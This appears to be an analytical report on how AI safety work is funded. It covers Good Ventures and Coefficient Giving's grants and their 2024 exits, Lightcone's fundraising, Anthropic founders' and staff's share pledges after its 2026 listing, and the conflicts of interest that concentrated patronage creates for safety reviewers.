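Buterin could have asked for a board seat or attached conditions to his gift, as Musk had done in 2015. He may have thought such terms unnecessary because he expected the gift to bring in $25 million at most, and a long negotiation would have been risky when he thought the tokens might soon be worthless. FLI could still have sold the tokens at once and used the proceeds according to a plan agreed with him.

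Buterin ended up with more say over part of the half that went to CryptoRelief. CryptoRelief spent some of its half on medical infrastructure in India and used some to support Balvi, his own research initiative.

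## Dustin Moskovitz: a patron who stayed but funded less widely

Dustin Moskovitz is by far AI safety's largest patron. Unlike Vitalik Buterin, who gave FLI its money in one go and then had no say over it, Moskovitz gives every year, so the groups he supports have to think about what he will fund next. In 2024 he stopped funding several kinds of work, some of it at organisations with few other donors to turn to, though his giving grew quickly in 2025 and 2026.

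### Who decides and who pays

Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) puts the wealth of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna at $20 billion. They signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, and Tuna founded their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna, reports that they have given more than $5 billion through Good Ventures.

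Good Ventures has no staff. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, looks for projects, investigates them and recommends grants, and Good Ventures decides whether to fund them. Tuna chairs Coefficient, and Moskovitz was on its board in 2024. Coefficient has no fortune of its own, so a project that Good Ventures turns down gets nothing unless another donor funds it.

Other donors are becoming more important. They provided about 15 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that they provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025. Both figures cover all causes, including global health and animal welfare.

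### AI safety spending since 2024

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives yearly totals for its grants in technical safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people). The figures for technical research come from Berger's letter.

| Year | AI safety commitments | Of which technical research |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million |
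| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Not published |

Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger had warned in March that its AI giving might not grow dramatically that year.

Committed money can take years to reach the recipient. Coefficient granted $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years to the safety laboratory Redwood Research. Grantees will therefore have less than the full billion dollars available to spend in 2026. The billion also includes an unknown amount from donors other than Good Ventures.

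Figures for earlier years are poor. Longterm Wiki cites an outside estimate of $336 million for 2017 to 2024. Since Coefficient reports half that sum for 2024 alone, the two figures probably don't cover the same grants.

### How much of the field depends on one donor

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated in January 2025 that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. His estimate left out government funding and AI companies' spending on their own research. He also wrote that groups Good Ventures was willing to fund often got about 80 per cent of their money from it.

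The 2025 and 2026 shares below come from adding up rough public estimates for the main funders.

| Estimate | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, January 2025 | Over half | Good Ventures' share of philanthropic AI safety money |
| Todd, January 2025 | Often about 80% | Good Ventures' share of one grantee's income |
| Main funders, 2025 | About 70% | Coefficient's share, including its other donors |
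| Main funders, 2026 | About 56% | The same, using expected giving |

If other donors supply a fifth of Coefficient's AI money, as they did across all its causes in 2025, Good Ventures' own share in 2026 would be a little under half. The 2026 figures are partly guesswork, based on the assumption that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, will move about $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation will give about $250 million. If both amounts were half as large, Coefficient's share would be about two thirds.

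Another calculation suggests the field was less concentrated even in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion for climate, about 20 times as much as for AI safety. AI safety would then have received $450 million to $750 million in 2024, and Coefficient's $168 million would be 22 to 37 per cent of it. But the multiple is approximate, which leaves the field's total income uncertain, and the $168 million may leave out some of Coefficient's policy grants, so Todd's estimate could still be right.

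Some grantees are trying to depend less on a single funder, and many of Coefficient's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. Each dollar from another donor can therefore let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

### The exits of June 2024

Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced in June 2024 that Good Ventures would leave a handful of sub-causes, which together made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants. By default it would not enter new causes in the near term, but it planned to keep increasing its giving in the remaining areas. Good Ventures wanted "a more manageable number of strategies on which our leaders feel more bought in". Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk".

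Good Ventures was giving roughly $600 million a year at the time, so the exits covered at most about $30 million of that. FTX's foundation had given close to that amount for AI by the time it collapsed, but the exits from AI work must have been smaller, because some of the cuts were to animal welfare.

Open Philanthropy didn't publish a list of the areas that lost funding, so readers pieced one together from what grantees told them. It included research on the welfare of wild animals, insects and shrimp, and research on digital minds, which concerns whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, said parts of the rationalist community had lost funding too. That community grew up around LessWrong and supplied many of AI safety's early researchers.

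Good Ventures was also unwilling to fund some right-of-centre groups working on AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, confirmed this but said the boundary was fuzzy and that critics had exaggerated it. His team recommended such groups to other donors, and he thought there was more money available for them than good projects to spend it on.

Habryka predicted that Open Philanthropy's staff would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but thought calling the change "huge" was a matter of judgement. His answer is good evidence that the exits went against some of his staff's recommendations, because he had a strong incentive to play them down.

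Good Ventures partly reversed the policy in October 2025. It became open again to funding work on digital minds and agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case.

### Two explanations for the exits

Habryka thinks Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024. By his account, a good project's risk to the couple's reputation then had to be obviously low, rather than just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. He thought this caution would backfire, arguing that research on strange and unfashionable questions had helped attract Jaan Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, so cutting it could leave the field with fewer future donors.

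Moskovitz answered critics in the public discussion of the announcement. He later deleted his account, so his comments appear without his name, but the replies identify him. He first agreed with Habryka's guess that he was avoiding work that might harm the couple's reputation or that was "weird" in ways that caused other problems. When readers took this to be mainly about publicity, he withdrew his agreement and called that reading an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He said that controversial grants also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money.

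Moskovitz's best example was a grant the couple made in 2019 to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still blamed him. He concluded that giving the money to an independent group to distribute would not protect him, because people would hold him responsible for its choices too.

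He also objected to some of the work itself. He did not want to learn about "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed only to discover I paid for the platform". He blamed rationalists for making room for such people by trying to judge an argument separately from who makes it and what it might lead to. He had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust the community by default, and he no longer fully trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement either. Tuna, by contrast, says in the Stanford PACS interview that she was slow to feel the urgency of AI safety and learned to let the people who understood it best set the direction.

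The two accounts largely overlap. Habryka later said that he too had meant more than publicity, and Moskovitz's examples show that he cared about his reputation. But a wish for better press doesn't easily explain what he kept funding. Another participant pointed out that most of the recent hostile coverage had concerned AI risk and FTX, yet Good Ventures was putting more money into AI risk. Moskovitz seems to have been willing to take criticism for work he believed in, but not for work he doubted or disliked.

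That is a reasonable position for a donor, and he wanted other people to fund the work he was leaving, but few others could. Habryka says Open Philanthropy had repeatedly discouraged him from building services that would bring in more donors. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. He wrote that he had felt donors were becoming more varied when FTX arrived, but that after its collapse, "Tomorrow, there will be more of us" no longer felt true.

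### A higher bar for everyone else

Todd, who had advised on grants in the 2024 round of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, guessed that the groups Good Ventures would not fund had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that to win a grant in that round, these groups had to look 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as groups that could also apply to Good Ventures. The fund had planned to give out $5 million to $15 million. It gave out more than $19 million and still left funding gaps.

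Todd's estimate is one adviser's judgement of one round, in an article encouraging people to donate. Coefficient Giving later claimed that it could typically find outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety (the last grants it thinks worth making). Coefficient was also looking for donors, and its comparison was different from Todd's, so its claim supports the direction of his estimate more than the size.

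Moskovitz's preferences explain only part of the gap. Foundations cannot legally pay for political campaigns, and many think tanks outside the United States don't want to appear influenced by an American funder. Muehlhauser added that some organisations preferred donors without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies (Moskovitz owns shares in Anthropic). Other groups had fallen below Open Philanthropy's standard.

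Some donors did respond. One reader of Todd's article said it had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of their OpenAI shares so they could give more away quickly. Longview now runs a fund for research on digital minds.

### How Lightcone looked for other money

Habryka writes in *Lightcone Infrastructure* that LessWrong was basically dead by 2016, a year before he began rebuilding it. Open Philanthropy later supported the site, but it stopped funding Lightcone's other programmes before Good Ventures left altogether. These included Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka had created so that donors besides Tallinn could give to important projects. He says he stopped most of his work on it in large part because of the cut. Open Philanthropy may have had good reasons to think Tallinn should pay, but its decision held back an attempt to make the field less dependent on a few donors.

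Lightcone then turned to its users, though it would take a great many of them to replace a foundation. The fundraiser it launched in late 2024 covered roughly half of its reduced yearly budget of $3 million, while Lightcone was also paying for its FTX settlement. In January 2025 Todd still listed it among the groups with a major shortfall. During the next fundraiser, a loyal supporter in Australia looked for someone to swap donations with, so that they could claim a tax deduction at home while the other person gave to Lightcone.

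In 2026 Habryka returned to the idea behind Lightspeed Grants. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announced a service through which several donors could consider the same applications and share the cost of grants. It was aiming for a round of $15 million to $25 million every three months. The tentative list of donors for the first round was:

- $10 million from Tallinn, if others gave at least $10 million
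- about $5 million from Moskovitz
- at least $5 million from two anonymous donors
- about $4 million from two grantmaking funds
- about $300,000 from two smaller donors

Without Moskovitz, the list totaled roughly $9.3 million, just short of what Tallinn required. So Moskovitz, who had stopped funding Lightcone, may have made its new service possible. He planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

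Each donor ranks the projects he wants to support, or the advisers whose rankings he trusts. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If Tallinn and Moskovitz both wanted to fund a $300,000 project, Tallinn would pay $200,000 and Moskovitz $100,000. Each donor keeps full control of his own money but can't block another donor's grants.

This arrangement fits what Moskovitz asked for in 2024, because other donors share the cost and the decisions, and nobody can spend his money on a speaker he loathes. Critics could still link him to grants that other donors make through the same service.

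Lightcone charges a 3 per cent fee. Four $20 million rounds a year would bring in up to $2.4 million, close to Lightcone's whole recent budget, but some of that would pay for checking recipients and sending out the money, and large donors get a discount. Funding also remains concentrated, with Tallinn and Moskovitz accounting for about 60 per cent of the first round.

### Proposals that nobody makes

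A donor who provides most of a group's income can influence it without refusing a request, because its staff learn what he dislikes and stop proposing it. Open Philanthropy also filtered ideas before they reached Good Ventures. Berger said in 2024 that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants likely to take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention. Habryka suspects that groups can reduce their chances of funding by criticising Good Ventures in public.

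The evidence that grantees hold back is mostly testimony. Habryka told Moskovitz that his decisions were having a chilling effect, and Moskovitz accepted this, saying it was not what he had wanted. His admission is some evidence, but he was relying on Habryka's impression of other people's feelings. Against this, Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental questions, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk, and that several grantees regularly criticised the leading AI companies.

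The two men also disagreed about why there was so little right-of-centre work to fund. Muehlhauser said his team had searched for years and found only a few promising projects. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do such work, partly because of its own earlier choices. A shortage of applications would fit either explanation. Nobody seems to have surveyed grantees about the projects they decided not to propose, so the effect is plausible but its size is unknown.

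Coefficient Giving's influence on what grantees do propose is much easier to show. The funder says it encourages its strongest grantees to consider spending more, for example on computing and higher salaries, and it is proud of cases where its staff prompted them to propose bigger plans. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with its latest grant.

Coefficient's mistakes affect the field just as widely. It committed only about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, a pace that Berger later called too slow. In Open Philanthropy's review of that year, he wrote that it had trouble hiring senior staff, was disappointed by its earlier grants, and did not notice soon enough that better AI models were making the research more useful. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, an independent fund that was already supporting such work, has raised only about $30 million in three years,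 far too little to make up the difference. When Open Philanthropy issued a detailed call for proposals in 2025, its spending on technical research more than tripled, across more than 200 grants. The call probably prompted some of those projects, but others could very likely have started a year earlier if a second funder of similar size had seen the opportunity first.

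## Anthropic's founders and staff as the next large donors

Anthropic's founders and employees could soon give AI safety a second source of money as large as Coefficient Giving, or much larger. Dario Amodei and his six co-founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it was developing AI safely. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), the offering price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion.

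The seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, but they have given away very little of it so far. The Utah broadcaster KSL values the pledged share at $112 billion at the offering price, more than five times the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

### Pledges, commitments and grants

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the founders' pledges were voluntary and revocable, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. For comparison, Elon Musk paid only a small part of what he had promised OpenAI. World Journal values the founders' pledge at $150 billion, which fits the shares' opening price on their first day better than the $83 offering price.

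Employees have made pledges of their own. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that about half of them take part in a scheme under which Anthropic adds shares to what they give. Anthropic adds three shares for each share given by longer-serving staff and one for each share given by newer staff. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch, gives estimates of $23 billion for the staff's pledges and $53 billion for the match. The match is probably the most certain of the large sums, since Anthropic has set shares aside for it, but it depends on employees keeping their pledges.

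Anthropic also announced in October that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic keeps control of the shares. Shareholders still had to approve the fund when Anthropic filed for its listing, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*. There was little doubt that they would, because the founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to investors. UA.News later described the fund as having received the shares.

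The table values everything at $83 a share. The figure for staff pledges is converted from TechCrunch's estimate, which seems to be based on a price of about $95.

| Source of money | Shares | Value at $83 | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | About 1.35 billion | $112 billion | Voluntary and revocable |
| Public Benefit Fund | About 850 million | $71 billion | Anthropic keeps control |
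| Anthropic's match | Over 550 million | $46 billion | Reserved, but depends on staff giving |
| Staff pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | Depends on staff keeping their word |

These add up to about $250 billion. Anthropic itself claims, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, that roughly 20 per cent of its shares will go to public purposes, which would be closer to $300 billion. Pledges that staff made after September may explain part of the difference.

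Known grants are tiny by comparison, and the best-publicised ones were not for AI safety. Anthropic itself gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco and promised $150 million for Claude Corps, a programme that places 1,000 fellows in nonprofits to teach them to use AI, especially Anthropic's own model. Anthropic also seems to have begun donating shares. Its adjusted operating profit for the third quarter excludes staff share awards and "non-cash charitable contributions", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. The adjusted figure is about $3 billion higher than the unadjusted one, so Anthropic can have donated at most about that much in shares that quarter.

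### When the shares become cash

Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after Anthropic's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait at least 60 days between making a plan and selling.

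The largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the first-quarter 2027 results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, so by mid-May at the latest. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the full schedule. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares before the spring, and the founders can't sell most of theirs for a year.

Some people already have cash. The founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth nearly $2 billion, in the offering. In February 2026 Anthropic had also let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. It is unclear how much of either sum has gone to charity. Even so, an AI safety group that hears of a large pledge this winter may not receive the money until well into 2027.

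### How much might reach AI safety

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what share of the money would go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of it would go to effective altruist organisations and AI safety research, but UA.News gives no figure for either.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* offers some support for that expectation. Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark have signed a public pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from four rival laboratories combined. But Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so those 30 are weak evidence of what the rest will fund.

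The money may also go to other causes. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing influenced many donors in technology, told KSL that this was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. At least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children. The Public Benefit Fund's announced interests are nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people and the effect of AI on jobs. In October, Anthropic had not yet said who would be eligible or when it would pay, as Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted.

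Even a small share of the pledged money would change the field. One per cent of the founders' pledge is about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. A tenth of the staff's pledges and the match, spread over ten years, would add about $660 million a year to AI safety, more than a third of what the main funders may give in 2026. These sums only illustrate the scale. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told KSL that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

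### Many donors and one share price

Perhaps 2,600 employees take part in the matching scheme, so no single donor's withdrawal could end all of this giving, as Musk's ended most of OpenAI's income in 2017. But the seven founders account for over 60 per cent of the money, excluding the company's fund.

All of it also depends on the price of one company's shares. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $81.91 on 24 November, below the offering price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. Over those four trading days the founders' pledge lost about $40 billion on paper, far more than all the philanthropic money AI safety has ever received. The shares may well recover, but a charity that had hired staff based on the opening price would have had to expect less money than it had planned for.

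Donations from Anthropic's staff are less exposed to clawbacks than FTX's were. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio, pointed out that employees earned their shares legitimately, so a bankruptcy court would not claw back their gifts even if the whole AI industry collapsed. FTX's money belonged largely to its customers, while Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's share price could still fall, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. A crash would shrink future grants, but charities would not have to return past ones. Charities can protect the value of donated shares by selling them quickly, as FLI did with Vitalik Buterin's tokens.

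The same crash could hurt other donors. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, which investors value based on many of the same hopes as Anthropic, and investors were selling AI shares in general in the weeks around Anthropic's listing.

Anthropic would probably also become less valuable if governments slowed the development of the most advanced AI, as many people in AI safety want. The field might then lose much of its income just as governments adopted the policy it wanted, when somebody would still have to check that companies were obeying the new rules.

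### Paying the people who check Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities in its models. The new version recommends that leading AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. *Transformer* suggests that nonprofits such as METR, which tests what AI models can do, would be natural candidates.

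Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, ran Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers. A reviewer might therefore have to judge Anthropic's safety claims while many of its own donors hold Anthropic shares.

A reviewer funded by Anthropic's staff might soften its findings without being asked, because its director would know that a damaging report could lower the value of the donors' shares. Donors also choose whom to support, and most people would rather fund work that makes their employer safer than work meant to shut it down. *Transformer* expects little of the money to reach MIRI or PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI's US branch, has accused Coefficient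 Giving of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Her group wanted the money, though, and Coefficient, which gave MIRI $15.9 million under its old name, could have had other reasons for refusing.

The usual reply is that employees choose the charities themselves, and that some joined Anthropic because they were frightened of AI, so they may welcome tough criticism of it. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic directs the money, but a weaker one on incentives, because thousands of people can share a financial interest without taking orders from anyone. The gifts are also less individual than they sound, because Anthropic adds three matching shares for each one a longer-serving employee gives.

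Anthropic also pays for oversight more directly. In September it announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation, including evaluators who work inside Anthropic. It has also given money to Public First Action, an AI policy group. Anthropic said that good regulation would mean "*more* scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". The transparency rules it favours would apply to Anthropic, since they cover the developers of the most powerful models. But Anthropic helps decide which proposals for regulating it get heard, because it chooses which advocates to fund.

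Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, objects to the whole arrangement. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she says in the Associated Press's *Anthropic announces ‘Claude Corps’ to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (2026). She argues that the public should decide what AI companies owe it. Her objection is strongest against the Public Benefit Fund, where the company decides what counts as a public benefit. It is harder to apply to METR or MIRI, which would still need funding until the public decided.

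### Moskovitz's stake and other safeguards

Moskovitz had this conflict of interest before Anthropic's employees did. He and Tuna invested early in Anthropic while paying for much of the research on whether companies like it were safe. KSL reports that a spokesperson told The New York Times they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally.

The transfer addresses the simplest worry, that the couple might go easy on Anthropic to get richer. But they have not disclosed which nonprofit holds the shares, so outsiders can't tell who controls them or what the proceeds will fund. If the proceeds go to causes the couple support, their charitable budget still grows when Anthropic does well. Selling the shares would do more to address this concern than naming the nonprofit, though both would help.

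Anthropic's scaling policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. How strict this rule is depends largely on how Anthropic interprets "financial interest". A reviewing charity that kept donated Anthropic shares would plainly break the rule. One that sold them immediately would probably comply, but it could still lose half its budget if Anthropic's employees became poorer or took offence. Capping how much of a reviewer's income can come from Anthropic shareholders would address this dependence more directly.

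Anthropic says it will not use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. That does not stop the company from paying for either with its other money.

Donors can also give through intermediaries. Employees can use donor-advised funds, and Coefficient has funds for particular causes that it invites donors to join if they want to give more than $250,000 a year. If a fund pools many donors' money, a reviewer has less reason to worry about offending any one of them. This protection depends on how independent the people choosing the grants are, and AI safety's professional grantmakers know many people at Anthropic.

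Turning to older foundations would not always avoid funders with a financial stake in Anthropic. In Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024), leaders of the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, which both fund work on responsible AI, said their organizations and the Nathan Cummings Foundation had bought shares in Anthropic.

### How recipients are preparing

The best-documented preparations are outside AI safety. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected others to give much more for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, found investors to help it supply many more phones. Its president, Nick Allardice, described his mood as "cautious optimism".

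Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, an area that Good Ventures left in 2024. He has met a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks the advisers who help them plan their giving may matter more. He told KSL that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Sam Anschell of Coefficient has urged organisations to expect more attention from journalists and to invest early in "high-integrity conduct".

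Kaufman drew a different lesson for small donors. He reasoned that if a great deal of money is coming next year, a dollar does more good now, and he planned his own giving accordingly. That makes sense for a donor who can cope with being wrong, but it is riskier for a charity, which might spend its reserves for the same reason and then have to wait longer than it expected for the new money.

No AI safety group appears to have publicly ruled out gifts from Anthropic's employees. FLI has a policy of turning down Anthropic's money, but it concerns the company rather than its staff.

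## What the cases have in common and what reliance on a few patrons cost

The five best-known patrons drew back for different reasons and left their recipients in very different positions.

| Patron and recipient | Sum paid | Share of recipient's income | Cause of the break | Warning | What the recipient could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel, MIRI | Up to $1.6 million | 36–50% around 2010, 15% by 2014 | MIRI's growing caution, later his changed beliefs | None known | Replace him with other donors within a year |
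| Musk, OpenAI | $38 million | About 70% of cash in 2017 | Wish for control | None; his main gifts stopped within a day | Turn to other rich backers, then to investors |
| Bankman-Fried, AI safety grantees | About $30 million | Varied; nearly all for CAIS in 2022 | Lost fortune | Eight days | Live on savings, apply elsewhere or stop |
| Buterin, FLI | About $500 million | About 99% in 2021 | FLI's change of course | Private complaints before he went public | Carry on as before |
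| Moskovitz, groups he left in 2024 | At most $30 million a year, all causes | Unknown; often about 80% for groups he funds | Doubts about the work, fear for reputation | Little; the news surprised grantees | Cut budgets and look for new donors |

The harm to a recipient depended mostly on whether the money had already arrived and how much other income the recipient had, and little on why the patron left. FLI could carry on after losing Buterin's approval because it had owned the money for years. The Future Fund's grantees had done nothing to offend their patron, but they still lost whatever they had not yet received. Thiel's departure had little effect on MIRI, but if he had left a few years earlier, MIRI would have lost between a third and a half of its income.

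The table lists only the famous departures, so we can't use it to estimate how often patrons leave. It omits patrons who stayed, such as Jaan Tallinn, who has been giving for almost 16 years.

### Lost money and lost time

The best-documented cost is lost money, most of it from FTX. AI safety lost perhaps $30 million a year in grants that the Future Fund might have continued, and recipients such as ARC and Lightcone had to repay several million more. Thiel's departure cost MIRI much less. These sums were large for the people who lost them but small compared with the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

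A recipient's income can swing sharply even when no patron has left. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous newsletter article, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The article treats the drop as a sign of fragility, but Redwood may simply have been between large grants, since charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year it is awarded. Redwood had savings to draw on, and a large grant from Coefficient followed, but a group without savings would have had to lay off its researchers.

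Lost time is harder to measure and probably did more harm. In *What just happened*, a retrospective on the field, Richard Ngo recounts that Holden Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 but did not take them seriously, largely because MIRI had no impressive endorsements. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led, made its first AI safety grant in 2015. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and has since worked in several parts of the field, counts this as eight years of being misled. The avoidable delay in funding was at most about four years, because Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna did not set up their foundation until 2011. But MIRI had four full-time staff in those years, and a modest grant would have doubled its size. Eliezer Yudkowsky later called it a "huge, huge mistake" that people hadn't spent more on alignment when it was "small and weird and unproven".

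The evidence is stronger for 2024, when Open Philanthropy hesitated to fund technical research and there was no other funder of similar size to do so instead. Because of FTX's collapse, Lightcone's director also spent most of a year dealing with the estate's claim, and some researchers returned to other careers.

### Research that one funder preferred

Ngo argues that Open Philanthropy's preferences also determined what people came to regard as AI safety research. MIRI, which had founded the field, ended up as a small niche within it. In 2017, he writes, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, almost $10 million to groups at universities and $3.75 million to MIRI. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy explained that year that agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, had gained little support among AI researchers. Ngo objects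 that most of those researchers did not yet take the danger seriously, so Open Philanthropy was trusting the taste of people who had missed the problem MIRI had spotted.

Ngo now works on agent foundations, and he acknowledges that this gives him an interest in the argument. Open Philanthropy had reasons besides prestige, since its 2016 review of MIRI's papers had been lukewarm. MIRI foresaw the danger, but that doesn't show that its mathematics would remove it. One early contributor to agent foundations replied to Ngo that he loved the subject but saw little connection between it and the AI systems companies are building now.

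Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who was active on LessWrong from early on, objected more sharply that MIRI still planned around 2013 to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team, so a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for an attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. He added that the plan's first step was to solve the theory, so it would at least have failed without much damage.

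The field had one large funder, so that funder's judgement settled this dispute for the field. With three or four funders of similar size, nobody would have needed to settle it. One could have backed MIRI heavily while another backed the universities, and the field would have learned from both. The grants are well documented, but nobody knows what MIRI would have discovered with ten times the money, so the evidence that the field lost out is only moderate.

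Newer applicants have a similar complaint. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, who closed his project after Coefficient declined his request for $1 million. He described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He had also lived on his own money through six-month grant cycles without any contact. As a rejected applicant he is not neutral, and AI companies had meanwhile released tools much like his, but with more funders he would at least have had a second opinion.

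### Reputation and conflicts of interest

FTX's fraud did clear damage to effective altruism's reputation, though the evidence that it hurt AI safety is much weaker.

A less dramatic problem is that the field's few patrons often own shares in the companies the field is supposed to watch. For example, SaferAI is a nonprofit that grades AI companies on their safety practices. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, its main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in May 2021, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. Anthropic consistently comes first in SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, which suggests that the ratings are honest. But a rival company could easily dismiss them by mentioning who funds SaferAI. SaferAI could have avoided this problem if more donors without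 such investments had been available.

There is no evidence yet that a regulator or journalist has ignored a safety group's findings for this reason. For now it is a weakness that opponents could use.

### The companies that the field helped to start

The most serious accusation is that the field's dealings with rich technologists helped create the companies it now fears. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), a hostile critique, makes this case. Thiel and Tallinn, both donors to MIRI, were early investors in DeepMind. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed FLI's open letter on AI safety and co-founded OpenAI within the year. FTX later invested in Anthropic.

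Landau-Taylor says this was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them the head of MIRI, whether warning people about powerful AI might inspire some of them to build it. By his account, both thought this entirely plausible, and neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. He is less reliable on some details. For example, he describes FLI as funded by Open Philanthropy when discussing its Puerto Rico conference, but Tallinn paid for that conference, and Open Philanthropy's grant to FLI came seven months later.

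Ngo cites Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which reports that Yudkowsky's endorsement of DeepMind "meant a lot" to Thiel because Yudkowsky had never recommended a company before. Thiel's colleague Luke Nosek then pushed hardest for the investment, so Yudkowsky's introduction helped but was not decisive.

The field played a larger part in OpenAI than its donors expected. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant in 2017 also bought Karnofsky a seat on the board. OpenAI received only about $133 million in donations, so the grant made up over a fifth of the total, compared with 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI had announced. Open Philanthropy and Musk, who gave $38 million, together supplied about half of OpenAI's donations, and both said they were worried about safety.

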